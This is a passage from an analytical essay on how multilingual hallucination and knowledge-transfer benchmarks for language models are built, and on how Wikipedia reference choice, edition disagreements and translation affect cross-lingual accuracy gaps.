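The raw rate was 10%, and the correction multiplied it by 0.60/0.75. The correction depends only on this ratio, so a mediocre detector can still give a good estimate if its false alarms and misses offset each other to the same degree in every language.

For the five languages with human labels, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues compared hallucination rates based on those labels with rates based on GPT-4's inserted errors. The correlation was 0.83, which they considered sufficient. But rates that correlate this well can still differ enough to affect a comparison of languages. With GPT-4's labels, Llama 3 8B had a hallucination rate of 11.8% in both Turkish and Russian. With human labels, the rate was 13.2% in Turkish and 10.0% in Russian, although the model's answers and the detector's marks were the same. Sindhi and Hebrew had only GPT-4's labels.

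A more basic problem is that questions from random samples of two Wikipedia editions may differ greatly in difficulty. Sindhi Wikipedia has few articles, and the filters remove the short and little-edited ones. Those that remain may be mostly about well-known subjects, such as countries and famous people, which models know from text in many languages. A larger edition like the Hebrew one probably has many long, well-edited articles about minor politicians and local history.

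The following invented figures show how this could hide a real disadvantage.

| Edition | Hallucination rate, famous subjects | Hallucination rate, obscure subjects | Share of famous subjects in the sample | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8% | 25% | 95% | 8.9% |
| Large | 5% | 20% | 30% | 15.5% |

The model is worse in the small edition's language on both kinds of subjects, but its overall error rate there is much lower. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

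Nobody has shown that this explains the Sindhi result, but some evidence suggests that the choice of pages matters. Hupkes and Bogoychev split their questions by how often people visited the source pages. The 11 models averaged 24% on the more popular half and 21% on the other, even though all the pages were among the most visited in their language. A random sample of pages from whole editions would include pages that are much more obscure, so the effect could be larger.

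GPT-4 may also have written easier questions in languages it handled less well. The manual check that the articles contained the answers covered Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, so it gives no direct evidence about Sindhi. It also didn't compare how hard the questions were. The minimum length requires more content in some languages than in others, because 2,000 Chinese characters contain far more information than 2,000 English letters.

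Another problem is that the detector was trained to count six categories of text as hallucinations, including contradictions, invented content, subjective statements and unverifiable statements. In the answers that people labelled, 1,120 of the 5,777 hallucinated passages (19%) were unverifiable. GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors into those answers, so the share may be different in ordinary answers. The published rates combine all six categories because the detector was too inaccurate at telling them apart.

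A true statement that the article omits, such as the novelist's teaching job, can therefore count as a hallucination here too. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues acknowledge that articles may cover a subject incompletely, and they rely on their filters to limit the resulting errors. The filters help, as does asking about something the article contains, but long answers usually include more than the question requires, and the article may not cover the extra material.

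These two distortions may work in opposite directions, since incomplete articles would raise the rate in small editions and a sample of easier subjects would lower it. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that models are equally reliable in all 30 languages, or that these effects offset a real difference. To tell which, evaluators could ask the models the Sindhi questions in Hebrew and the Hebrew questions in Sindhi, judging each question's answers against the same article in both languages.

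### Keeping to a passage instead of recalling facts

*A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, whose test is called MultiWikiQHalluA, reports higher hallucination rates for Danish and Icelandic, which seems to contradict the Sindhi result. The rates below are the shares of answers with at least one token marked as hallucinated.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
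| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

MultiWikiQHalluA measures faithfulness to a given text rather than factuality. Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer word for word, so a model could answer every question about Iceland correctly from the passages alone.

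The two findings are compatible because the models in the Sindhi study had to answer from memory. A small model may read and reproduce Icelandic text poorly even if its knowledge of the subjects people ask about is no worse than in other languages. The studies also cover different languages. Four languages are enough to show that these models had trouble with Icelandic, but they are weak evidence for a general relationship with resource level.

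MultiWikiQHalluA also takes its passages and questions from each language's own Wikipedia edition, so differences in the subjects covered could affect its results. These differences probably matter less than in a memory test because the model is given a passage containing the answer, though some passages are harder to read than others.

The detector is a bigger concern. For each language, GPT-5-mini rewrote correct answers to include errors, and a small classifier learned to find the altered words. Its published accuracy is about 90% in both Danish and German, but this was measured on more of the same artificial errors and doesn't establish how often it wrongly flags a correct Icelandic answer. Icelandic speakers could check a few hundred of the flagged answers to find out how much of the 18% to 60% reflects real errors.

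## When language editions disagree or frame a subject differently

Even when evaluators ask the same question in every language, the Wikipedia editions they use as references may contain different answers. These differences fall into four main kinds, and labeling claims only as supported or unsupported causes a different problem with each.

| Kind of difference | Real example | Is there one correct answer? |
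|---|---|---|
| Outdated or mistaken figure | One edition gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 metres, another as 8,848 | Yes |
| Different definitions | The Korean article on the BMW iX calls it a crossover SUV, the English one an electric sport utility vehicle | One for each definition |
| Dispute between communities | The Spanish article on the Falklands War favours Argentina, the English one Britain | For the events, but not for the blame |
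| Difference of emphasis | A Dutch table of mountaineers records winter ascents, the Italian one records gender | Both versions can be entirely true |

### Outdated and mistaken figures

Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, compared tables from nine geography articles in English, German, Chinese, Italian and Dutch. The English edition had the newer height for Everest, a metre greater than the older one. The researchers attribute the difference to the mountain's growth, but at the rate they give, about 2 millimetres a year, growing a metre would take 500 years. The newer figure more likely comes from the height of 8,848.86 metres that China and Nepal announced in December 2020 after new surveys.

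This question has one correct answer, but if the reference page is outdated, the benchmark marks the current height wrong and the old one correct. A single outdated number therefore lowers coverage and raises the false support rate.

The death rate on K2, the second-highest mountain, is 29.5% in the Chinese table and 26.5% in the Italian one. The German table lists 80 deaths and 302 ascents. Cappa and colleagues treat this as a third value, 26.4%, but 80/302 rounds to 26.5%, so the Italian and German editions agree. These rates divide deaths by successful ascents. Many climbers turn back, so the share of all climbers who die is lower, and a model that correctly stated that share could be marked wrong.

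Nine hand-picked articles can't show how common such errors are. A better estimate exists for contradictions within the English edition. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, describe CLAIRE, a program in which a language model searches Wikipedia for statements that contradict a given fact. They ran it on 700 random facts from a November 2024 copy. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The true share is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

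One of their examples is François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the creation of the title to 1492.

Contradictions like this also affect benchmarks. FEVEROUS, a test for fact-checking systems, uses Wikipedia as its evidence. Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the claims it labels as supported conflict with something else in Wikipedia, so the label depends on which article the annotators used. In AmbigQA, whose questions are supposed to have unique answers, the figure was 4.0%.

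Min and colleagues assumed that FActScore's reference doesn't contradict itself. Using only one page per person makes this assumption more plausible, because conflicting statements are often on different pages. Evaluators who add pages or whole language editions to improve coverage will also add contradictions.

Software can't yet remove these contradictions reliably. Given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact, CLAIRE, using the now-old GPT-4o, rated the contradicted one as more suspicious 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of its false alarms came from translation. For example, it treated a Japanese album title and its English version as conflicting names. These errors would presumably be more common in a comparison between editions, which Semnani and colleagues left for future work.

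### Different definitions

Semnani and colleagues also sorted 331 confirmed contradictions by type. More than half (54.7%) were numerical, and in many of these the numbers differed by exactly one. Another 10.6% came from different definitions of the same term.

Two articles can give different populations for the same city without either being wrong. Paris has about 2 million inhabitants within its city limits and more than 10 million in its urban area. A judge who compares the bare claim "Paris has 2 million inhabitants" with the larger number will probably reject it. Splitting an answer into atomic facts can cause this problem, because it may separate a number from the words that defined it.

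Classifications vary in the same way. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of checking whether the English article on the BMW iX contained the Korean article's statement that the car is a crossover SUV. InfoGap, the method described earlier for comparing articles fact by fact, found a match, but comparing the statement directly with the English article did not. Both checks used the same articles and the same language model, so only the checking procedure can explain the difference.

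### Disputes over wars

Language editions sometimes disagree because the communities that write them disagree. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) summarise a 2020 study in which Oeberst and colleagues compared articles about 35 conflicts between groups. Each edition portrayed its own group as less immoral and less responsible for the conflict than the other side, as in the articles on the Falklands War.

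The bias also depends on who writes an article. According to *How article category in Wikipedia determines the heterogeneity of its editors*, the higher the share of editors from one country, the more responsibility for an international conflict the article assigns to the other side.

Who caused a war is partly a question of fact, such as which army crossed a border first, and partly a moral or legal judgement. The factual part can have one correct answer, but there may be no judgement that both sides accept. A benchmark that labels claims as supported or unsupported still treats the reference page's account as correct.

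Xia and Gomez-Zara's own study is much larger, covering 16,058 articles in 20 editions about 2,542 battles from 158 wars since 1900. They translated everything into English, and translated the English articles into Spanish and back so that every text had been through translation. They then used a program to extract who did what to whom, and a word list to score each side's power, its agency (how much it acts on its own initiative) and how positively the text presents it. If one army traps another, for example, the first gets the higher score for power.

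The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions portrayed their own side as more powerful and more active than the enemy, and the English edition portrayed its own side as more active. The Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions did the opposite. The other 13 showed no significant difference. These results are compatible with those of Oeberst and colleagues, because an article can portray the same group as both weak and blameless.

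Much of the pattern reflects who won the battles. Across the 20 editions, the correlation between a side's share of victories and its advantage in the power score was 0.95. The Japanese edition's own side won 61% of its battles, while the Arabic edition's own side won 31%. An article that describes a defeated army as weak may be accurate. However, some differences between languages remained after Xia and Gomez-Zara accounted for battle outcomes and editing patterns.

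Editions whose communities hadn't taken part in a war gave similar accounts of it, which scored between 0.7 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 means identical. A benchmark is therefore most at risk when its questions cover events in which speakers of a tested language took part.

### Differences of emphasis

An article can favour one side without containing a false sentence. *Linguistic evidence of in-group bias in English and Spanish Wikipedia articles* (Álvarez, Oeberst and colleagues, 2020) found that bias in articles about international conflicts is usually implicit.

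Russian war articles, for instance, often mention medals. The article on the Battle of Robat Karim says a soldier who died leading a bayonet charge received the Cross of St George posthumously. In favourable descriptions of the edition's own side, "award" made up 3% of the verbs in Russian, compared with 0.02% in Japanese and 0.01% in Hebrew. An article that leaves out the medal is no less accurate, just as the Dutch table of mountaineers isn't wrong for omitting gender.

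If the reference leaves out a fact, such as a medal, a model that mentions it loses a point. A support score also can't detect one-sidedness. A model could describe only one army's dead and still score 100%, because every claim would be true and in the reference. Evaluators who want to measure this kind of bias need a separate test.

### When a small group controls an edition

A language edition's account doesn't always fairly represent its community's view. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports on a Wikimedia Foundation investigation into a group of administrators who had effectively controlled the Croatian edition from 2011 to 2020. Administrators have special powers, such as blocking other editors. The Foundation found that the group had systematically produced articles with "overt historical revisionism" and that its members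 appeared to be friends and political allies. Taking over the edition didn't require many people, since fewer than two dozen editors made more than 100 edits a month in 2014.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) credits volunteer editors with much of the work of removing these administrators. It also quotes the Foundation's 2021 assessment, which compares the takeover to the capture of a state's institutions. The assessment partly blames the 2003 decision to have separate editions for closely related national varieties of one language, which gave nationalism a larger role in each. But the Serbian and Bosnian editions don't seem to have been taken over in the same way, so the split can't be the whole explanation. Xia and Gomez-Zara's summary of this research adds that administrative power was concentrated in the Croatian edition and more widely distributed in the Serbian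 one.

Having editors from many countries may also offer some protection against bias. Johnson and Lescak note that diverse communities seem to be better at keeping articles neutral. The English, French and Arabic editions have editors from many countries, while the Croatian and Japanese editions each draw most of their editors from one country.

Outside help came slowly. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, quotes the assessment's conclusion that the wider Wikimedia community's procedure for discussing such problems had also failed to solve this one.

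A benchmark that used a copy of the Croatian edition from those years could have marked revisionist claims correct and accurate ones wrong, and its scores would not have revealed the problem. A comparison with the Serbian edition might have revealed contradictions, but not which edition was right. Disagreement between two editions is therefore weak evidence that a question is open.

### How disagreement changes the scores

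Suppose the English and Spanish articles on a war agree on 90 points and contradict each other on the other 10. Four hypothetical models each write about all 100 points in both languages, and a perfect judge checks each answer against the article in the same language.

| What the model writes about the 10 disputed points | English score | Spanish score |
|---|---|---|
| The English article's account, in both languages | 100% | 90% |
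| The Spanish article's account, in both languages | 90% | 100% |
| The account in the article of the language it is writing in | 100% | 100% |
| Both accounts, saying whose they are | 91% | 91% |

A model that always gives the English account appears ten percentage points less accurate in Spanish, although it makes the same claims in both languages. The model that switches accounts to match the language has perfect scores and no cross-lingual gap, but it contradicts itself on ten points. If those points are matters of fact, at least ten of its 200 claims are false.

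A model that reports both accounts makes 110 claims in each language. Each language's article supports 100 of them, assuming that it doesn't mention the other side's version and that the judge accepts the attribution to its own side. This model gives readers the most complete picture but scores nine points lower than the one that contradicts itself.

### Which article models follow

Models that receive conflicting articles often switch from one account to the other. Ki and colleagues tested this with WALDO, a benchmark of 11,888 questions, each written in English and one other language (Bengali, Chinese, French, Japanese or Korean). They looked for facts that editors had added to a non-English article since 2020 and that the English article lacked. A language model then wrote a question about each fact in both languages.

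The researchers then had a language model insert a conflicting fact into the English article. For example, the Japanese article on Shintaro Tsuji says he spoke about his anti-war views on TV Tokyo, but the altered English article names Nippon TV.

Each of the eight models received both articles in random order, with the question in one of the two languages. To limit answers from memory, the researchers used only questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, and only those it got wrong without the articles. This left 968 to 5,129 questions per model.

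The table shows how often GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, gave the answer from the non-English article.

| Other language | English article lacks the fact: asked in that language | English article lacks the fact: asked in English | Articles conflict: asked in that language | Articles conflict: asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100.0% | 96.2% | 81.5% | 20.4% |
| Chinese | 99.3% | 99.3% | 87.5% | 23.9% |
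| Japanese | 98.7% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 25.0% |
| Korean | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.0% | 17.0% |
| Bengali | 95.6% | 99.3% | 88.5% | 19.8% |

GPT-5.5 had almost no trouble using a fact that appeared only in the other language's article. The three small open models did worse, giving the fact 12 to 18 percentage points less often when the question was in English. When the articles conflicted, all eight models tended to follow the one in the question's language. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 points more often when asked in that language than in English.

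Three further tests help rule out other explanations. When the researchers put the original fact in the English article and the altered one in the other article, the pattern reversed, and GPT-5.5 gave the original fact 76.5% of the time in English and 20.4% in the other languages. When both articles contained the same fact, the language of the question made almost no difference to the larger models. The preference also persisted on 100 questions when the researchers included four web documents alongside the two articles.

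The researchers inserted the conflicts in WALDO by altering facts, mostly details such as names, dates and numbers, so it doesn't test real disputes such as who was to blame for a war. In a real dispute, an article might cite its sources or mention that others disagree, which would give a model more information to use.

The instructions also limited models to a single sentence citing the most relevant document, which left little room to report a disagreement. The 55.7-point difference therefore reflects which article models choose when they have to choose one, not how often they would fail to mention a conflict when a user gave them room to explain it. The researchers also turned off the larger models' reasoning modes where possible, and newer models may behave differently.

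Extra training reduced the difference in the three small models from about 60 points to less than 5. The difference was also below 5 points when the researchers repeated the experiment with the original fact in the English article. But this kind of training requires someone to specify in advance which of the two answers the model should give, which is hard in a real dispute.

If a chatbot that searches the web behaves this way, a benchmark that checks each answer against the edition in the answer's language will reward it for switching answers between languages. An AI judge given evidence in two languages might also favor the passage in the language of the claim, in which case adding more editions to the reference would do little to settle conflicts. WALDO didn't test models as judges, but evaluators could use a similar design to do so.

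### Should the answer be the same in every language?

Ki and colleagues argue that when the available evidence can't settle a conflict, a model should show users the conflict, whatever language they ask in. Otherwise people see only the evidence in their own language. An Argentine and a Briton who each ask a chatbot about the Falklands could both become more certain of their views without learning what the other side believes.

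Language also doesn't reliably indicate what a user thinks or where they live. People in Spain and Argentina both ask questions in Spanish, and many people in both India and Pakistan use English. A model that adapts its account of a border to the language of the question has to guess which country's position the user wants. In the Croatian case, a model that adapted to the local edition would have repeated revisionist history to the readers already most exposed to it.

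There are also good reasons for answers to differ. Readers in different countries may expect different definitions and reasonably want more detail about people and places they know. Local editors can be better informed. Vu and colleagues found that the Spanish and Arabic editions were better references than the English one for well-known local people. Because so much of the available text is in English, requiring answers to match across languages could spread the English account, with its mistakes and omissions, to everyone.

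These arguments mostly concern different kinds of disagreement. Everest has the same height in every language. Answers can give different populations for a city if each one says what area it covers, and a change of emphasis is harmless if it doesn't mislead the reader about the subject as a whole.

The hard cases are disputes over blame or territory. Giving both accounts in every language seems better than giving a different one depending on the language. It also addresses much of the concern about English dominance, because English speakers would see the other side's account too. But someone has to decide which accounts deserve inclusion. Presenting the Croatian edition's revisionism as one of two reasonable views would have been misleading, even if done consistently in every language.

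## What remains of the gap when the reference is held fixed

Checking answers against the whole internet almost removed the gap between Spanish and Bengali, but it left Arabic 7 to 14 points behind Spanish. A model can therefore be less accurate in one language even when the reference is good. Parallel questions test this more directly, because all the languages share one answer key.

Models still do worse in some languages on these tests, and the gap can be large. Interpreting the gap requires knowing why the models get questions wrong.

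### Four ways to get a question wrong

Suppose someone asks a model, in Spanish, where the invented Bengali novelist taught. It can fail for four reasons.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned where she taught | It fails in every language, however often people ask |
| Access failure | It learned the fact from Bengali text but can't recall it when asked in Spanish | It answers correctly in Bengali and fails in Spanish |
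| Misunderstanding | It misreads the question, perhaps by confusing her with someone else | It fails even when the prompt includes a passage with the answer |
| Unstable answer | It names a different school from one attempt to the next | Its most common answer is right, but single attempts are often wrong |

Instability and poor access can overlap. If the model names the right school in only three of ten attempts in Spanish, the answer is unstable, and poor access may be the cause. Separating poor access from missing knowledge still matters in practice, because asking again in Bengali can get around an access failure but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

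### Exam questions in 91 languages

The largest recent test, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), takes more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions and their answers from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 91 languages and 86 countries. GPT-5.5 translated all the questions into English and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
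| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere | A law of physics |
| Region-conditional | The answer depends on the country | The voting age |
| Region-anchored | The question is about one region, but the answer is widely documented | A capital city |
| Region-embedded | The question is about one region, and mainly local sources document the answer | A traditional musical instrument |

The scores below are averages in which every language counts equally.

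| Model | All questions, original language | All questions, English | Region-anchored, original language | Region-embedded, original language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5% | 71.3% | 86.1% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5% | 70.2% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.1% | 66.8% | 79.4% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3% | 64.7% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
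| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5% | 59.2% | 65.4% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 47.0% | 38.4% | 29.5% |

All four commercial models did better in the original language than in English. Most of the open models did worse, including both Llama models.

Multiple choice makes the differences look smaller than they are, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing and guesses on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, *k* for Llama 3.1 8B is about 13% in the original languages and 29% in English. The figures for GPT-5.5 are 70% and 62%.

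Part of the commercial models' advantage in the original language probably comes from poor translation. On region-agnostic questions, Gemini scored 5.6 points lower in English and GPT-5.5 scored 2.7 points lower. A physics question shouldn't be harder in English, so translation probably damaged some of these questions. On region-embedded questions, Gemini lost 11.9 points and GPT-5.5 lost 9.1. Subtracting the region-agnostic loss leaves a little over 6 points for each, which could mean that models recall local facts better in the local language.

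But local terms are also harder to translate than physics terms. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the collection, with 28,000 questions. A question about a Bengali synonym or verb ending may make little sense in English, however much the model has learned.

The drop from region-anchored to region-embedded questions is better evidence of a real weakness. It averages 14.5 points for the commercial models in the original languages. GPT-5.5 also drops by 19.1 points when all the questions are in English, so trouble reading the original languages can't be the main cause. But the size of the drop depends on how GPT-5.5 sorted the questions, and the line between the types is blurry. Two people who sorted a sample of 100 questions agreed on 76. Questions about local customs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to how widely the answers are documented.

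Pairing each question with its translation also gives four possible outcomes. The shares below are derived from the published scores on the three question types that concern a region.

| Outcome | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 65.2% | 19.9% |
| Right only in the original language | 11.6% | 13.0% |
| Right only in English | 4.4% | 24.0% |
| Wrong in both languages | 18.8% | 43.1% |

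Questions can fall in the two middle rows because of guessing as well as access failures. Random guessing would be right only in the original language on 18.75% of questions, and only in English on another 18.75%. Llama's 13.0% is therefore weak evidence that it stores local facts it can't retrieve in English.

Most of the 24.0% seems to come from a general difficulty with the languages. Of the regional questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, it missed 57.5% in the original language. For region-agnostic questions the figure was 54.2%, only 3.3 points lower. Romanou and colleagues made this comparison for 24 models, and the difference never exceeded 5.8 points.

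### Questions missed in both languages

Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if their models, taken together, did no better than chance on it in either language. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% are knowledge-dark. The share is 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, each based on more than 5,000 questions.

They suggest that the models most plausibly lack this knowledge. That may be right for many of the questions, but there are three reasons for caution.

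- Only 4 of the 23 models in this analysis are commercial. If those four answered a question correctly and the other 19 missed it, the combined score would be 17%, which is below chance. A knowledge-dark question isn't necessarily one that the best models get wrong.
- Many of the Ghanaian and Nigerian questions are in languages with very little digital text, such as Ga and Tyap. A model may misread the original and then also fail in English because the translation is faulty.
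- Models that don't know an answer should score near chance, but on about half of the Ghanaian and Nigerian knowledge-dark questions they scored significantly below it. For Qatar, which has only 259 questions, this was true of almost all of them. Scoring that low requires many models to choose the same wrong option, either because they share a misconception or because the answer key is wrong.

The Galician scores also suggest a problem with the data. The highest score, from Gemini 3.5 Flash, was only 31.7%, although Galician is very close to Portuguese. Badly extracted questions or a faulty answer key seem more likely explanations than a lack of knowledge.

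In a smaller study of closely related languages, *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare the opening sections of Cantonese Wikipedia articles with those of their Mandarin counterparts, and Bavarian openings with German ones. The annotators looked for facts that appeared only in the Cantonese or Bavarian opening and wrote questions about them in Mandarin or German.

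| What six open models received | Cantonese facts, asked in Mandarin | Bavarian facts, asked in German |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 8–20% correct | 12–24% correct |
| The opening of the Mandarin or German article | 10–33% | 12–27% |
| The opening of the Cantonese or Bavarian article | 69–89% | 60–81% |

The models could usually find the answer when they had the right text, so misunderstanding explains only a minority of the failures. Without that text, they sometimes invented an answer. When asked where the folk dance Hiatamadl got its name, Qwen 2.5 72B said the name meant roughly "here we dance" in a dialect from around Vienna. According to the Bavarian article, the name comes from a song about a shepherd girl.

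Pei and colleagues didn't ask the questions in Cantonese or Bavarian, so their results can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to access it. The facts may also appear elsewhere, since the annotators found the answer further down the Mandarin page for 32% of the Cantonese questions and further down the German page for 44% of the Bavarian ones.

### Facts that a model knows in only one language

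To find access failures, evaluators need facts that a model probably learned in one language but not in others. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) uses Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. Gemini wrote a question from each article and translated it into the other 11 languages, and people checked the results. The final set has 384 questions, each in 12 languages.

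Wikipedia supplies the questions here, but the answer key is the same in every language. The benchmark reports two scores:

- overall success: how often the model is right both in the language asked and in the source language, meaning the language of the article
- transfer: of the questions it answers correctly in the source language, the share it also answers correctly in the language asked

Gemini 2.0 Pro had an overall success of 41.6% and a transfer score of 65.0%. Dividing the first by the second shows that it answered about 64% of the questions correctly in the source language. In about 36 of every 100 attempts, it didn't give the right answer even in the source language. In another 22, it was right in the source language but wrong in the language it was asked in. These 22 are strong evidence of model failure, because the model, question and correct answer stayed the same across languages.

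Goldman and colleagues then gave a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, progressively more help.

| Help given with the question | Overall success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3% |
| The name of the source language | 41.4% |
| The source language and the article's title | 47.4% |
| The passage with the answer, in the source language | 94.3% |

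Given the passage, the model answered 94.3% of questions correctly, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the original failure rate. But the gain doesn't measure how often the model failed to recall facts it had learned, because the passage also supplies facts it never learned. Naming the source language is a better test of recall because the name reveals almost nothing about the answer, and it raised the score by about 7 points. The title is a less reliable test because it can be the answer, as in a question about who dubs Brad Pitt.

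A shared alphabet makes access easier. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian (with only 16 German questions) and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Indonesian isn't related to the European languages in the test, but it uses the Latin alphabet, and its scores were about as high as theirs.

Names seem to cause much of the remaining gap. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) replaced the names in the translated questions with their source-language spelling. This recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost, although some of the gain may come from correcting mistranslated names.

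ECLeKTic assumes that if a fact has no article in a language, it is also rare in that language's training text. Where this is wrong, a model may have learned the fact in that language too, and the transfer score is too high. The benchmark may therefore understate access failure.

Changing the language a model reasons in gives further evidence. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ECLeKTic. Compared with answering directly, reasoning in the question's language added 6 points on average and reasoning in English added 9. Letting the model consider where the fact came from and then choose a language added 15. The models received no new information, so they must already have stored many of the facts they had failed to give.

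English wasn't always the best language for recalling a fact. Diskind and colleagues also found a 16-point gain on general facts about subjects with Wikipedia articles in all the tested languages. Access failure therefore also affects facts that a model could have learned in the question's own language.

### Teaching models invented facts

Nobody outside the major developers knows exactly what data they trained their models on. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and training a model on them in one language.

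Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, held the reference fixed in a benchmark called CLKT_X. They invented 400 people, each with a birth date, a death date and a Polish city of residence. They trained models on questions and answers about all 400 in English and about half of them in a second language, then asked the models about the other half in that second language. For comparison, they asked versions of the models without this training about 400 real people.

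| Language asked | Real people: share of Llama 8B's correct English answers it also got right here | Invented people: accuracy after learning the facts in English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 93.6% | 46.8% |
| Italian | 89.8% | 46.1% |
| Polish | 92.3% | 27.9% |
| Chinese | 93.8% | 26.6% |
| Japanese | 93.6% | 14.9% |

The results for real people may overstate how easily knowledge moves between languages, because the model could have learned many of those facts separately in several languages. When it could have learned the facts only in English, it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly in every other language. The best result for any model in the main comparison was 46.8%.

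Lasik and colleagues tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they taught the facts through a short round of extra training. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead trained models from scratch and mixed 2,048 invented facts into the training text. They varied how often each fact appeared in each language, then fitted this equation to the model's accuracy when questioned in language A:

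accuracy = α + β_A × (appearances in A) + β_B × (appearances in B)

The ratio β_B/β_A measures how much one appearance of a fact in the other language helps, compared with one in the language of the question. Averaged over both directions, the ratio for English and Arabic was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in a model with 7 billion. In the larger model, a fact would have to appear about 17 times in the other language to help as much as one appearance in the language of the question.

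Gaber and colleagues then trained a model on two copies of English with the same words and grammar but separate tokens, so the model received the word "river" as two unrelated symbols. Facts still didn't transfer, with a score of −2.6%, effectively zero. When the two versions of each token shared half of their internal representation, the score rose to 82.7%. This may help explain why a shared alphabet matters in ECLeKTic, because languages with the same alphabet can share tokens, especially in names.

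Commercial models transfer knowledge much better than these experimental ones, judging by their scores of 60% or more on ECLeKTic. They are far larger, and some of the facts may have appeared in their training data in several languages. However, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found that a strong presence in the English training data was necessary but not sufficient for a fact to transfer to Persian.

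### What happens inside the model

Researchers can sometimes see an access failure happening. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.2 3B with the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the logit lens shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer.

Researchers asked a model in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish for simple facts, such as the main religion of Thailand. The model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. When it was correct, the answer usually appeared first in English, in the middle layers, and the model converted it to the other language near the final layers.

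In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the correct English answer appeared inside the model. If the model had converted all of these correctly, its accuracy would have been about 38%. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer was never ranked first.

At least some of the facts behind that 78.3% were already in the model. Lu and colleagues added two fixed signals to the model's internal activity, one to promote recall of facts and one to promote translation. Neither signal contained the answers, but together they raised accuracy by an average of 19 points. These results come from one small model and five languages with plenty of digital text, so the percentages may be very different for other models and languages.

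*PolyFact* (2026) reports the same kind of failure. A model asked in Spanish retrieved "London" but didn't produce "Londres". Whether that counts as a false answer depends on the judge. A strict grading program would mark "London" wrong, although most Spanish readers would understand it.

### Reading the same text in another language

ECLeKTic suggests that models seldom misunderstand a short factual question when they have the relevant passage. Results are less reassuring for harder questions and for languages with less digital text. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models professional translations of 150 articles in 18 languages. The questions and correct answers stayed the same, the models always answered in English, and only the language of the passage changed.

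On open-ended questions that required inference or interpretation, the average score was 0.456 with the English passages and 0.078 lower with those in the target languages, a drop of about 17%. The score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one.

Portuguese, which has plenty of digital text, scored 0.061 below English, while the other 16 languages averaged only 0.016 below Portuguese. Much of the 17% may therefore come from using English as the source language. The correct answers were in English, so a model reading the English passage could reuse its wording, while one reading a translation might choose a synonym and lose points.

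There is still some evidence that comprehension is worse in languages with less digital text. The gap tended to grow as resource level fell (a correlation of −0.59), although Swahili had a smaller gap than Portuguese. When raters had a preference in side-by-side comparisons, they chose the answer based on the higher-resource language 61.6% of the time. However, they agreed poorly with each other when they scored answers one at a time.

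### Answers that change from one attempt to the next

In most of these tests, the model answers each question only once, so an answer that would vary if the question were repeated can be mistaken for an access failure. Piratla and colleagues argue that this variation explains most of the cross-lingual gap.

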